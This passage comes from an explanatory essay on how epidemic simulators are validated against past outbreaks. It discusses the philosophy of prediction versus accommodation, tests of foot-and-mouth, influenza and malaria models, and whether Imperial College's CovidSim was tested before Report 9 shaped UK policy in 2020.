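Bregman and Langmuir's bell curve modelled only diagnoses, not infections. Without treatment, AIDS typically developed about ten years after infection, so many of the people who would fall ill in the 1990s already had the virus when they made their projection. The CDC used a method called back-calculation, which combines estimates of how many people were infected with the time the disease takes to develop. This described the process much better, but according to *Chronicle of an Epidemic Foretold*, the CDC's projections still started too high and came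 down towards the reported figures over four rounds, as estimates of infections and incubation times improved.

### Why a match cannot prove a model right

*Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* (Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz, 1994) argues that matching the record does not prove a model correct. The paper discusses models of groundwater and rock chemistry, which regulators were using to judge sites for nuclear waste, but the argument is general. A correct model with correct inputs will match the record, but concluding from a match that the model is correct is a mistake logicians call affirming the consequent. Oreskes and colleagues give the example of someone who promises to stay at home and work on a paper if it rains. A visitor who finds them at home working can't conclude that it is raining.

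Errors can also cancel out without anyone noticing, as in the invented town, where a typing error made up for the model's failure to let people stay at home.

Oreskes and colleagues are sceptical even of tests on held-out data, because they think modellers almost always end up using those data for calibration too. They call the result "forced empirical adequacy". They also cite a review of five groundwater models whose predictions researchers later compared with what happened. None of the predictions was accurate, in some cases because the modellers had calibrated the model on too short a period.

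Oreskes and colleagues concluded that nobody can validate a model of a natural system. Rykiel (1996) noted that ecologists could find some authors calling validation essential and others, including Oreskes and colleagues, calling it impossible. The disagreement is partly about what "validation" means. Oreskes and colleagues rejected the claim that a test can establish that a model represents the real process. Someone who means only that the output agrees with the record well enough for a stated use can accept their logic and go on testing. Oreskes and colleagues also say that a match gives a model some support, and that many matches of different kinds give it more.

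### Does a prediction count for more than a fit?

The failure of the AIDS projection suggests that a model should be judged only on data its makers did not use to build it. Philosophers have argued about this rule since the nineteenth century. They say that a theory accommodates data it was designed to fit, and predicts data it fits without having been designed to.

On this definition, a prediction does not have to come before the event. Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, gives the example of Mercury's orbit. Astronomers had known about its odd drift for decades, but Einstein apparently did not use it to construct general relativity, so the theory counts as having predicted it. Similarly, a simulator can predict part of a past outbreak if the modellers did not use that part in their work.

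The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) describes the dispute. William Whewell argued that if a theory correctly predicts something surprising, it cannot have done so by chance. John Stuart Mill thought such successes impressed only the ignorant, and John Maynard Keynes called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary".

A thought experiment by Patrick Maher makes Whewell's side appealing. One person watches 99 coin tosses, reports the results and predicts that the next toss will be heads. Another predicts all 100 tosses in advance, and the first 99 predictions turn out to be right. Most people would trust only the second person about the last toss, because 99 correct predictions are strong evidence of a reliable method, whatever it may be. Most philosophers who favour prediction now defend some version of this more modest view, that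 predictive success matters because it is evidence about the method.

*Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* (Hitchcock and Sober, 2004) gives the version of this argument most useful for simulators. A modeller overfits when the model has so much freedom that it matches the random quirks of one data set along with the lasting pattern, and then does worse on new data. Hitchcock and Sober suggest that accommodation, or building a model to fit known data, is a defective method only when nothing guards against overfitting. Safeguards include testing on held-out data and using a model with little freedom to adjust.

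Colin Howson's example, also in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, shows that accommodation can give real support. Someone repeatedly draws a ticket from an urn of black and white tickets, replacing it each time, and finds that 60% of the draws are black. They then propose that about 60% of the tickets in the urn are black. The data strongly support this hypothesis even though it was built from them, because there is good reason to trust the model of the draws and only one number had to be estimated.

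Steele and Werndl (2013), in *Climate Models, Calibration, and Confirmation*, extend this to comparing models. They use Bayesian probability, in which data support one model over another if the data were more probable under that model. When a model has adjustable parameters, the probability of the data depends on their settings, so the modeller averages over the settings instead of relying on the best fit alone, and gives more weight to settings that were plausible beforehand.

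Suppose a rigid simulator can produce four different epidemic curves and a flexible one can produce a hundred, with each simulator's curves equally probable beforehand. Exactly one curve from each simulator matches the record. The probability of the record was 1 in 4 under the rigid simulator and 1 in 100 under the flexible one, so the match favours the rigid one by 25 to 1, even though both fit perfectly after calibration.

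Whether a wrong model can reproduce a past epidemic depends on how much freedom modellers have to fit it to the outbreak, not on its total number of parameters. CovidSim has hundreds of parameters, but any that modellers take from a census and leave fixed give them no extra freedom to match a death curve.

The philosopher John Worrall argues instead that data used to set the parameters within a general theory support those settings, but not the theory itself. On his view, Seattle's COVID-19 deaths could show which settings Covasim should use there, but not whether Covasim is a good simulator. Steele and Werndl reply that the data can support both the settings and the theory, as long as some other model would have made the data less probable. They seem right, but the condition is demanding. This condition also explains why the Bombay fit deserves so little credit. The SIR model matches the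 deaths only with settings that were implausible to begin with, so the deaths have a low average probability under the model when each setting is weighted by its initial plausibility.

Held-out data may still be needed. Steele and Werndl (2016), in *The diversity of model tuning practices in climate science*, later found that some standard statistical methods favour separate data. One is cross-validation, in which the modeller leaves out part of the data, fits the model to the rest and scores it on the missing part. It is also practical because the modeller doesn't have to list every epidemic that a large simulator might have produced and say how plausible each was, which hardly anyone can do.

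Dellsén adds an argument for accommodation. Researchers who predict a result may be tempted to falsify data to make the prediction look true, whereas those who fit a model to existing data have no such motive. The argument carries less weight for epidemics, where health agencies usually collect the data and modellers only use them.

Having few adjustable numbers doesn't guarantee that a model that matches past data is right, either. The bell curve that Bregman and Langmuir used has only three, for its height, centre and width, and it matched six years of data. But an epidemic whose growth was merely slowing could have produced much the same data, and so could one that was about to level off for a decade. The data were about equally probable in all three cases, so the match gave no reason to prefer the bell curve.

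## Which simulators have been tested on past outbreaks, and what did the tests find?

Most published simulators have probably never been tested against a past outbreak. For *Evolution and Reproducibility of Simulation Modeling in Epidemiology and Health Policy* (2021), Jalali, DiGennaro and colleagues collected 1,613 simulation studies from the half-century up to 2016. They examined 100 closely, half of them highly cited and half chosen at random. Three of their criteria were whether the modellers calibrated the model, reported how well it fitted, and evaluated and tested it. On average, 42% of the random studies and 48% of the highly cited ones met these criteria. That difference could easily be due to chance, so an official can't assume that a famous simulator has been tested.

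The sample includes models of cancer and heart disease as well as epidemics. In the review of 536 individual-based COVID-19 studies, which is closer to the subject, 35% reported validating their model. Outsiders can rarely run the missing tests themselves, because nearly half of the 1,613 studies gave no equations and only about 2% of the 100 that Jalali and colleagues examined closely shared their code.

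Even the 35% may flatter the field, because modellers use the word "validation" for very different exercises.

### Validation without an outbreak

Khalil, Abdel-Aziz and colleagues (2010), in *An Agent-Based Modeling for Pandemic Influenza in Egypt*, built an individual-based model of H1N1 influenza from the Egyptian census. They wrote that reliable field data were hard to find, so they validated the simulator against the SIR equations, which they regarded as already validated. They simulated an epidemic among 300 people for 50 days and compared the result with an SIR curve with an R0 of 3. The curves differed in height and smoothness but had the same general shape, which the modellers accepted as agreement. The two runs also had different starting conditions, with 0.01% of the population infected in the SIR run and 1% (3 of 300 people) in the simulator.

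This was closer to verification than to validation, and a weak check even of the code. Almost any program in which people infect each other and then become immune will produce a curve that rises and falls. A closer match would also have been awkward, because modellers add homes, schools and workplaces to capture what they expect the SIR equations to miss. Khalil and colleagues still went on to use the simulator to compare control measures for a country of 73 million people.

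Modellers can also build a lot of historical detail into a simulator without testing its results. In *Using cultural, historical, and epidemiological data*, Sattenspiel, Dimka and Orbann (2019) modelled the 1918 influenza pandemic in a fishing village of 503 people, based on St. Anthony at the northern tip of Newfoundland. They took each resident's age, sex and household from census records, and daily routines from newspapers, diaries, photographs and government reports. On a Tuesday morning, for example, a simulated father is probably on his fishing boat, his older children are at school, and his wife is at home or visiting neighbours, while on Sundays the villagers go to church.

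With these routines, epidemics were faster and larger on average than in an earlier version where people moved at random. The modellers also noticed that epidemics peaked unexpectedly early when people took six days to become infectious. They suspected that the first case was then becoming infectious on a Sunday, in a full church. An SIR model could not show such an effect, because it does not represent days of the week.

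However, Sattenspiel and colleagues compared their simulated epidemics with a real one only by showing a graph of influenza cases in San Francisco in 1918, which rose and fell quickly, as the simulated cases did. They said they had not measured the fit because they were more interested in the general pattern of epidemics than in predicting future ones. That aim is reasonable, but it means there is almost no evidence that the simulator produces realistic epidemics, even though the evidence for how its simulated people behave is unusually good.

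### Foot-and-mouth disease: the models and the cull

The most detailed test of an epidemic simulator may be one based on Britain's 2001 foot-and-mouth epidemic in cattle and sheep. Records show which farms reported the disease, which had their animals culled as a precaution, and when. During the epidemic, models shaped a very costly policy before anyone had tested them.

The traditional response to foot-and-mouth disease is to ban livestock movements and slaughter the animals on infected farms and on "dangerous contacts", farms that vets believe the virus may have reached. In March 2001 modellers argued that this was too slow. The Imperial College team recommended slaughtering the animals on infected farms within 24 hours and all livestock within 1.5 kilometres of those farms within 48 hours, according to The Scientist's *Mathematical predictions for foot and mouth disease*. At the end of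 March the government adopted a similar rule, with a 48-hour target for slaughtering livestock on every farm that shared a boundary with an infected one. This policy became known as the contiguous cull.

By the end of the epidemic, 2,026 farms had reported infection. Officials had culled animals on about 8,570 others as a precaution and on 250 more as suspected cases, according to *The role of pre-emptive culling in the control of foot-and-mouth disease* (Tildesley, Bessell and colleagues, 2009). Disease control killed about 4.2 million animals. A further 2.3 million died in a welfare scheme that the long movement ban had made necessary.

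In *Use and abuse of mathematical models* (2006), Kitching, Thrusfield and Taylor blamed "unvalidated predictive models" for driving the culling policy. They estimated that about ten million animals died and called the episode a warning of how people can abuse models "in the interests of scientific opportunism".

Alex Donaldson made a more specific complaint. He ran the Pirbright laboratory that diagnosed the disease and sat on the government's scientific advisory group. In *Lessons to be learned from foot-and-mouth outbreaks* (Donaldson, 2016), he objected that the Imperial model ignored which species a farm kept, although cattle, sheep and pigs differ greatly in how much virus they give off and how much it takes to infect them. The model also assumed that the virus infected a whole herd at once and that the animals then gave off as much virus as possible until they were slaughtered. Both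 assumptions would exaggerate the danger to neighbouring farms.

The critics also argue that the contiguous cull came too late to matter. *Destructive tension* (Mansley, Donaldson and colleagues, 2011) concluded that the traditional measures had brought the spread under control seven days before the cull began. Donaldson dates the national peak of new infections to 21 March at the latest. That day, Roy Anderson of Imperial College said on television that the infection would not peak for many weeks. Even reported cases, which lag behind infections, peaked in late March and early April, so his prediction looks wrong on either measure.

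Even with an early peak, the cull may have helped by making the epidemic decline faster. Nobody observed the infections directly, so vets used the age of the animals' lesions to estimate when each farm was infected.

The critics' totals also overstate how much of the culling resulted from the models. Donaldson himself writes that only one of the three new methods, the contiguous cull, came from modelling. The others were a cull of sheep within three kilometres of infected farms and the slaughter of animals on suspicion alone. Official records list 3,619 farms as contiguous culls, about a third of all the farms where officials culled animals to control the disease.

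Modellers have accepted some of the criticism. Chis Ster and Ferguson (2007), in *Transmission Parameters of the 2001 Foot and Mouth Epidemic in Great Britain*, acknowledge that the first Imperial model, which Ferguson co-wrote, matched the number of cases over time, but that its makers had not tried to match where the cases occurred. This gap is serious because a policy of culling animals on neighbouring farms depends on how far the virus travels. *Foot and Mouth Disease*, an account by another team at the University of Warwick, describes the estimation of parameters in 2001 as "somewhat ad-hoc", because the main aim was to produce useful predictions quickly.

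The Warwick modellers still defend the policy. According to their models, more than three times as many farms would have been affected if officials had culled only infected ones, while faster culls from the start and an earlier contiguous cull would have cut the damage by three quarters. But the critics reject this kind of model, so these figures cannot settle the argument.

### Foot-and-mouth disease: farm by farm

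Tildesley, Deardon and colleagues (2008), in *Accuracy of models for the 2001 foot-and-mouth epidemic*, asked whether such a model could identify the farms that the disease had reached. They used a refined version of one that Matt Keeling and colleagues had developed during the epidemic, not the Imperial model. It covers all 188,496 British livestock farms, and the rate at which farm *i* infects farm *j* is:

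rate = susceptibility of *j* × infectiousness of *i* × K(distance between them)

The first two terms depend on how many cattle and sheep each farm has. K falls with distance, and the modellers had estimated it from traced contacts between farms.

They set seven parameters separately for each of five regions so that simulated epidemics matched the region's running totals of farms and animals reported infected or culled. They also adjusted the amount of culling over time to match the actual outbreak. They didn't use the identities of the affected farms in the calibration, so those identities served as held-out data.

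The fitted parameters make a farm with 100 cattle about six times as easy to infect as a farm with 100 sheep in Scotland, but less than half as easy in Wales, even though the virus and the species were the same in both places. Tildesley and colleagues attribute such differences partly to farming practices and partly to the way the formula handles herd size. The parameters therefore don't measure biology alone, and they need to be checked before they are used in a new region.

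Starting from the situation on 23 February, the simulator gave the right final status (infected, culled or untouched) for 92.5% of farms. Most farms in Britain were never at much risk, and the published counts show that predicting no epidemic would have been right for 94.6% of farms.

The modellers saw this problem and looked separately at the farms that had reported infection. A typical simulated epidemic infected only 12% of those farms. That is better than chance, since scattering the same number of infections around the country at random would have hit about 1%.

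Some of these misses were less serious than they look, because the simulator culled the farms before they could report the disease. On average, it infected 230 of the farms that had reported the disease in reality and culled another 733 as a precaution. Nearly half of the farms infected in reality therefore lost their animals in the simulation, compared with 3.5% of the farms that escaped infection. The outbreak record also contains errors. Vets often declared a farm infected from clinical signs alone, and only 77% of the 1,720 farms recorded as infected whose samples went to a laboratory tested positive.

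Tildesley and colleagues tested how accurate predictions could be by using one simulated epidemic to predict another with identical settings. Only 13.5% of the infected farms matched. They concluded that the simulator was about as accurate as the randomness of an epidemic allows, because a slightly different sequence of early infections sends the disease to different farms.

This is a sensible benchmark, but the pass mark depends on the simulator being tested. If a model leaves out something important, such as which farmers share machinery, the effects of that factor will be represented as chance. The model's runs will then differ more from one another, which lowers the pass mark. The 13.5% is therefore a limit for this model, and a better one might beat it. Tildesley and colleagues expected that adding more differences between farms would make the runs more alike.

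The regional results are less uniform than the national one. They are expressed as odds ratios. An odds ratio here is the odds that a farm was really infected if the simulator infected it, divided by the odds if the simulator did not. A ratio of 1 would mean that the simulation did not help identify which farms were infected.

| Region | Simulator predicting the real epidemic | Simulator predicting itself |
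|---|---|---|
| Great Britain | 13.4 | 15.6 |
| Cumbria | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Devon | 4.0 | 4.9 |
| Rest of England | 9.0 | 17.6 |
| Wales | 5.7 | 11.4 |
| Scotland | 26.1 | 27.4 |

In Wales and most of England, one simulated epidemic predicted another about twice as well as it predicted the real one, so chance does not seem to explain all of the simulator's errors there. In Cumbria, the worst-hit area, the two ratios agree, but both are low, as they tend to be wherever the disease infects a large share of farms. Still, an official in Cumbria would have learned little from one simulated epidemic about which farms to protect. Much of the national ratio of 13.4 must come from predicting which parts of the country were in danger.

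Combining many runs helped. The modellers ran 250 simulations and listed the farms infected in more than 17.5% of them. This list was about as long as the list of farms actually infected, and it contained a quarter of the real cases. Lowering the threshold to about 12% expanded the list to roughly 5,000 farms, which included half of the real cases. An inspector responsible for 188,000 farms could use the longer list to decide which to watch most closely, as long as it wasn't presented as a prediction that all 5,000 would be infected.

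The simulator fell further short of what was possible on the precautionary culls. It identified 20 to 25% of the farms culled this way, whereas over short periods one simulated epidemic could predict more than 60% of the culls in another. The simulated culls were easier to predict because the program applied fixed rules. In the real epidemic, local vets could spare part of a farm, and from late April the government exempted some cattle and rare breeds. In their work on culling, Tildesley, Bessell and colleagues also found large differences between regional control centres and a tendency to cull sheep, although farms with many cattle were at higher risk.

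The national curve matched much better than the individual farms did, partly because the modellers had fitted the regional totals that make up the curve. Totals are also easier to predict than which farms will be infected, even for a modeller who knows the risks exactly. If 1,000 similar farms each have an independent one-in-ten chance of infection, the number infected will usually fall between about 80 and 120, but only about a tenth of the farms infected in one run will also be infected in another.

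Modellers have not always been clear about how well their models predict which farms will be infected. *Wrong, but Useful* (Christley, Mort and colleagues, 2013) compared what modellers wrote for different readers. One scientific paper claimed that its model could "in many cases predict exactly which farms would become infected". A government report published a year later, which shared an author with that paper, said that results for single farms were too uncertain to be of much use, and the 12% figure supports this.

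The farm-level record also didn't resolve Donaldson's objection about how herds give off virus. Tildesley and colleagues cite an analysis of the 2001 data that found no evidence that a farm's infectiousness changed over time, and they attribute this result to the quality of the data. A simulator with the biology wrong could therefore have passed the same test.

### Pandemic influenza in 1968 and 2009

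No country has a register of influenza infections as complete as Britain's register of farms. Tests of global influenza simulators have mostly checked how well the simulators predicted when the epidemic would reach each city or country.

Rvachev and Longini (1985), in *A Mathematical Model for the Global Spread of Influenza*, reconstructed the pandemic that broke out in Hong Kong in 1968. They modelled 52 large cities, each with its own equations for infection and recovery, and used airline data to move people between them every day. They estimated the disease parameters from the Hong Kong epidemic, then simulated the spread to the other 51 cities. Those cities could therefore serve as a test, although the modellers were working 17 years later and knew how the pandemic had gone. The simulation broadly reproduced the timing of the spread, and they argued that data from the first city could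 be enough to forecast the rest of a pandemic.

Correctly predicting when an epidemic will arrive does little to predict how severe it will be. *Multinational Impact of the 1968 Hong Kong Influenza Pandemic* (Viboud, Grais and colleagues, 2005) compared deaths over the pandemic's first two seasons and found that 70% occurred in the first season in the United States, but 70% occurred in the second in the European and Asian countries studied. A health official in London could have known exactly when the virus would arrive and still have prepared for the worst season a year too early.

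The H1N1 pandemic of 2009 allowed a harder test, because modellers had simulators ready when it began. Merler, Ajelli and colleagues (2011), in *Determinants of the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of the 2009 H1N1 Pandemic in Europe*, used an individual-based model with parameters based on information available by early June 2009. The simulator reproduced Britain's two waves, a large one in early summer and another in the autumn, and the single main wave that moved from west to east across the rest of Europe. Britain had a summer wave because it received more infected travellers from Mexico and the United States early on, and its schools were still open when the virus began to spread. The summer holidays then interrupted the epidemic. The simulated infection rates by age also agreed broadly with blood surveys.

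This is better evidence than a fitted curve, because the school calendars and travel figures did not come from the epidemic data. But the modellers did the work after the pandemic and knew which pattern they had to explain.

In *Real-Time Numerical Forecast of Global Epidemic Spreading* (2012), Tizzoni, Bajardi and colleagues checked predictions about the 2009 H1N1 pandemic that their team had published in advance. Their simulator, the Global Epidemic and Mobility Model, divides 220 countries into 3,362 local populations connected by air travel and commuting. The team had calibrated it on the virus's early international spread, estimating an R0 of about 1.75. In September 2009, they predicted that the pandemic would peak in the northern hemisphere in October or November. Seasonal influenza usually peaks after the new year, so a forecast that assumed an ordinary season would have been wrong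 by months.

When the team later compared the predicted peaks with surveillance data from 48 countries, the timing agreed well. The predicted timing changed little when they added information that nobody had during the pandemic, such as how many people already had some immunity and how many would accept the vaccine. The predicted number of people who would fall ill depended on that information. A hospital could therefore use the simulator to estimate roughly when its busiest weeks would be, but the simulator was much less reliable for estimating how many patients would come. The Montreal simulator had the same weakness.

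### Malaria in Garki

Malaria modellers can measure part of the transmission process directly by catching mosquitoes. *A Malaria Model Tested in the African Savannah* (Dietz, Molineaux and Thomas, 1974) used data from the Garki project, in which the World Health Organization and the Nigerian government repeatedly tested villagers' blood and counted mosquitoes in northern Nigeria.

The main input to their model is the vectorial capacity, C. It measures how many new infectious bites the local mosquitoes could pass on, per day, from one infectious person. If y is the share of people who are infectious, each uninfected person becomes infected at the rate:

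h = g × (1 − e^(−Cy))

The constant g sets an upper limit, so infections rise with the number of mosquitoes but eventually level off. The model also allows for people who catch malaria again before they have cleared the last infection. If new infections arrive at rate h and a person would clear a single infection at rate r, that person recovers at rate h/(e^(h/r) − 1). When h equals r, recovery slows to about 58% of its normal rate. People also gradually acquire immunity, which helps them recover faster.

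Dietz and colleagues estimated the human parameters from blood surveys from before the project's control measures began, and took the vectorial capacity from the mosquito catches. The model then gave the share of people with parasites in their blood by age and season. It agreed fairly well with the surveys, including the high rates in children and lower rates in adults. Measuring the mosquitoes separately left the modellers less freedom to adjust the model to match the surveys.

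The test was still limited, because the human parameters came from the same district as the surveys used to test the model. A good match under ordinary conditions also can't show what the model would predict once the project sprayed houses and handed out drugs. The test covered infection but not illness or deaths, which the model did not represent.

### Timing, totals and places

Simulators reproduced timing better than any other feature that modellers had not fitted. The 2009 predictions got the timing of the peak right in many countries, even though it broke the usual seasonal pattern. Simulators have been less accurate at predicting the size of an epidemic than the fitted curves suggest. The foot-and-mouth simulator matched the number of infected farms because its makers had calibrated it to regional totals. To predict the size of an epidemic, as in 2009, modellers needed data on immunity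 and vaccination that they did not get in time.

Simulators could reproduce an epidemic's spread from region to region, but they could not predict which farms it would reach. This limitation mattered in the 2001 foot-and-mouth epidemic because a cull takes place on particular farms, though it may not matter to a health minister deciding when to open extra wards. The decisions of the people carrying out the cull were also harder to simulate than the disease.

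In each of the foot-and-mouth, influenza and malaria tests, people who had built the simulator also chose the outbreak, the data and the standard for success. Such tests can still be honest, and Tildesley and colleagues did publish an unflattering figure of 12%. But modellers whose simulator fails badly have little reason to publish the result, so the published tests probably make simulators look better than they are.

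## Was CovidSim tested on past epidemics before it informed policy in 2020?

CovidSim grew out of an influenza simulator that Neil Ferguson of Imperial College London and his colleagues published in 2005. They used past influenza pandemics to set some of its parameters. But they did not compare a simulated epidemic with the full course of a real one in the main text of their influenza papers or of the COVID-19 report that made the simulator famous. Before 2020, researchers who adapted the influenza version to Montreal came closest to a retrospective test, and their forecasts were mediocre.

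### How past pandemics entered the simulator

In *Strategies for containing an emerging influenza pandemic in Southeast Asia* (2005), Ferguson, Cummings and colleagues simulated the 85 million people in Thailand and a 100-kilometre zone around it to find out whether antiviral drugs could stop a new strain at its source. They estimated two of the simulator's five main transmission parameters from data on infections within households, and adjusted the other three until infection rates by age resembled those of the 1957 pandemic. They described this calibration as qualitative.

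Ferguson and colleagues estimated R0 from the growth in deaths during the 1918 pandemic. The result depends on the average time between a person becoming infected and infecting someone else, which most earlier modellers had put at about four days. Their estimate of 2.6 days lowered R0 for 1918 to about 1.8.

A year later, Ferguson, Cummings and colleagues adapted the simulator to Great Britain and the United States in *Strategies for mitigating an influenza pandemic* (2006). They now estimated R0 at 1.7 to 2.0 for the first wave of 1918, from deaths in individual cities, and at 1.5 to 1.7 for 1957, from national UK data. They ran most scenarios at 1.7 and 2.0. They also assumed that people have twice as many contacts in schools as in workplaces, because children had caught influenza more often than adults in past pandemics.

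All of this is calibration. To test CovidSim retrospectively, the modellers could have estimated R0 from the first weeks of the 1957 pandemic in Britain, run the simulator, and compared its output for the later weeks with the record.

Ferguson and colleagues made two comparisons that came closer to a test. In the 2005 paper, they plotted their estimate of how infectious people are over time against measurements of the virus in deliberately infected volunteers. The two agreed well. The modellers had not used those measurements in their estimate, so this was a fair check against independent data, but it tested only one component of the model. They also noted that an R0 of 1.8 implied that 50 to 60% of people would catch the virus, which was consistent with past pandemics. This comparison covered only a single total, and they had taken R0 from one of those pandemics.

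The 2006 paper describes "more detailed model validation" with data from past pandemics as a priority for future research.

### What American advisers concluded in 2006

That October, a committee of the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government on health, held a workshop on six models of pandemic influenza. The committee published its conclusions in *Modeling Community Containment for Pandemic Influenza* (2006). The six models included the Imperial simulator and one by Germann and colleagues at the University of Washington, the Hutchinson cancer centre and Los Alamos National Laboratory.

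Both teams ran individual-based models for the whole United States. But in the Imperial simulator people were most infectious early in their infection, while Germann and colleagues kept infectiousness constant. Isolating the sick therefore achieved less in the Imperial simulator, because more of the transmission had happened by the time anyone identified a case. The Imperial team also assumed less transmission in schools, so closing them helped less.

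Even so, both teams and a third from Virginia Tech found that combining measures could greatly reduce transmission. The committee did not treat this agreement as strong evidence. All three teams had worked on the same policy questions, with the same measures and outcomes, so it was "not surprising" that their results were similar.

The committee thought policymakers would be wrong to treat any of the models as an "exact roadmap" for the next pandemic. It wanted modellers to develop and validate their simulators further, and found that most of the work it had seen lacked a realistic measure of uncertainty. It still considered the models useful in the meantime for setting out the options and showing which unknowns mattered most.

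At the same workshop, Ferguson presented an analysis of the 1918 pandemic in 16 American cities that did reproduce whole epidemic curves. He and his colleagues used a simple transmission model that was separate from the simulator. To get a good fit, they had to assume that people voluntarily reduced their contacts when deaths rose, in addition to any official measures.

The influenza simulator left out such changes. Ferguson and colleagues acknowledged this in 2006 and said the peak in their high-transmission scenario was therefore probably a worst case. If they had run the simulator for those 16 cities, it would probably have matched the curves poorly for the same reason.

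### Report 9

Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues (2020) published *Report 9* on 16 March 2020, with results from a version of the model modified for COVID-19. They kept the basic structure and replaced the disease parameters. They took an R0 of 2.4 from the early growth of the epidemic in Wuhan, and also tried values from 2.0 to 2.6. They estimated, largely from Chinese data, that 4.4% of infected people would need hospital treatment and 0.9% would die. They then set the number of early infections so that simulated deaths matched the total recorded by 14 March.

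The team kept the doubled school contacts in CovidSim and still justified them by children's infection rates in influenza pandemics. They said the resulting contact patterns matched surveys of who meets whom. However, nobody knew whether children spread the new virus as readily as influenza.

The table gives the main results for Great Britain with an R0 of 2.4. Hospitals could provide at most about 5,000 critical-care beds. In the last two scenarios, which cover two years, the government switches distancing (and school closures, where included) on and off according to the number of new critical-care cases. The ranges reflect different thresholds for switching these measures on.

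| Scenario | Deaths | Critical-care beds needed at the peak |
|---|---|---|
| No measures and no change in behaviour | 510,000 | 180,000 |
| Three months of case isolation and household quarantine, with distancing for over-70s lasting a month longer | about 250,000 | about two-thirds fewer |
| Case isolation, household quarantine and distancing for everyone | 85,000–98,000 | 9,700–11,000 |
| The same, with schools and universities also closed | 8,700–39,000 | 1,200–4,900 |

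The best-known figure, 510,000 deaths, depends little on the simulator's detail. In the SIR equations, an R0 of 2.4 leads to about 88% of people being infected. If 0.9% of them die, there are about 515,000 deaths in a population of 65 million. The agreement is partly luck, because only 81% of people caught the virus in the simulator. Still, anyone who accepted the R0 and the death rate would have expected hundreds of thousands of deaths if nobody did anything.

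Comparing policies required a more detailed model, and a historical test would have been most useful for that comparison. The results depend on assumptions about behaviour, such as that general distancing would cut contacts outside the home, school and workplace by 75%. Ferguson and colleagues wrote that the simulator reproduced the effects of such measures found in epidemiological studies, but they did not name the studies or give figures. They also warned of "very large uncertainties" about transmission, how well the policies would work and how people would behave.

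### How much did it influence the government?

*Report 9* concluded that the only viable strategy was suppression, meaning measures strict enough to make cases fall. Britain went into lockdown a week later. *Software Engineering Standards for Epidemiological Modeling*, a critical study of the simulator's code, called the Imperial results "decisively important" in the government's deliberations. The government's web page for the report, *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand*, said the modelling had informed policymaking and described it as the best assessment of the evidence at the time.

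Matt Keeling of the University of Warwick called it a "myth" that Imperial's model, CovidSim, was solely responsible for the lockdown (Science Media Centre, *expert reaction to reanalysis of model used for Imperial Report 9*). Several groups were sending results to the government's scientific advisers. At a House of Lords hearing on 2 June 2020, Ellen Brooks Pollock of the University of Bristol said there were perhaps seven groups and 40 models (Select Committee on Science and Technology, *The science of Covid-19*, official transcript, 2020).

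The agreement between models is a good reply to anyone who blames the lockdown on one program, but it is weak evidence that the advice was right because the models were so similar. Keeling told the committee that he would expect similar predictions from different countries because their models shared the same basic structure, and Ferguson said that most differences between groups came from how they interpreted the data. Agreement between the influenza models in 2006 was weak evidence for the same reason.

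The timing of the change in advice also suggests that new data mattered more than the simulator. According to *Report 9*, the team reached its conclusion about suppression only in the previous few days. The team had new estimates of critical-care demand from Italy and Britain, double the earlier planning figures, and firmer information about how many patients hospitals could take.

### Releasing and rerunning the code

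The Imperial team did not publish its original code with the report. It worked with Microsoft, GitHub and volunteers organised by the Royal Society to produce a cleaned-up version, now called CovidSim. Ferguson told the committee on 2 June that his team had just released the files needed to reproduce *Report 9*. The same day, the journalist Ross Clark, in *Why can’t Neil Ferguson’s Imperial model be replicated?*, discussed the dispute over a Swedish study based on the model.

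The results could be reproduced, but only in the sense that the same program gives the same numbers. *CovidSim Report 9*, deposited by Ferguson, Nedjati Gilani and Laydon, has a certificate from CODECHECK, a scheme where an independent person runs a study's code and checks the output against the published results. Another group later got exactly the published figures from the original, unreleased code, but only on Microsoft's cloud computers. Its attempts on a Linux machine failed.

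In *Effect of school closures on mortality from coronavirus disease 2019*, Rice, Wynne and colleagues (2020) at the University of Edinburgh reran the scenarios with the new code and got essentially the same tables. The small differences arose because the new version used a different population dataset and assigned people to schools and workplaces differently, and because the team counted deaths in every wave. Random draws changed total deaths by about 5% and the date of the peak by about five days. The timing of an outbreak in a single town was uncertain by months.

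Rice and colleagues also explained an odd result in the tables published in March. In the model, three months of isolation, quarantine and distancing for over-70s, intended to reduce the epidemic without stopping it, cut deaths by 49%. With school closures added, deaths fell by only 29%. Closing schools held back the first wave, so fewer young people became immune. Once the measures ended, a second wave spread among them and then reached the elderly.

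This result depends on the government lifting every measure after a few months and then doing nothing to slow the second wave. Keeling and Mark Woolhouse of the University of Edinburgh both considered this unrealistic.

Rice and colleagues describe the model as "independently validated and verified". An Imperial spokesperson welcomed their study as confirmation that the modelling had been "robust, reproducible and sound". Rerunning the code can by itself show only that the results are reproducible. Keeling told the Science Media Centre that he could not tell whether the Edinburgh team had examined the model's assumptions or only rerun the code.

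### Comparing CovidSim with Britain's first wave

The Edinburgh team also compared CovidSim's output with recorded deaths. They simulated all four main measures (isolation, quarantine, general distancing and school closures) from 23 March 2020 and set the early infections so that the simulation reached about 15,600 deaths by 9 April. When they varied R0, the simulated death curve came closest to the recorded one with a value between 3.0 and 3.5, above the 2.0 to 2.6 in *Report 9*. The simulated epidemic also had to start earlier than the report had assumed.

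An error in the assumed growth rate matters a lot when modellers estimate infections mainly from deaths, because people who die of COVID-19 may have caught it three weeks earlier. If infections double every five days, as *Report 9* assumed for the early infections it fed into the simulator, they grow about 18-fold in those three weeks. If they double every three days, which Rice and colleagues thought possible for early March, they grow 128-fold. A modeller who assumed five days when the true doubling time was three would underestimate current infections by a factor of about seven.

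The later fit is encouraging, but it is another calibration, and Rice and colleagues acknowledged that changes to other parameters might have worked as well. For example, an R0 of 3 with an 80% cut in transmission and an R0 of 2.4 with a 75% cut both leave each case infecting 0.6 others. The epidemic's growth before lockdown could help distinguish the two, but Britain was testing few people then.

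The best fit also implied that about 10% of people had caught the virus in the first wave. Antibody surveys available in June 2020 suggested about 5%, while a later estimate for England was around 10%. Even the later agreement is little evidence of how well CovidSim represents the spread of the virus, because any simulator that matches the number of deaths and assumes that 0.9% of infected people die will get the number of infections roughly right if that percentage is right.

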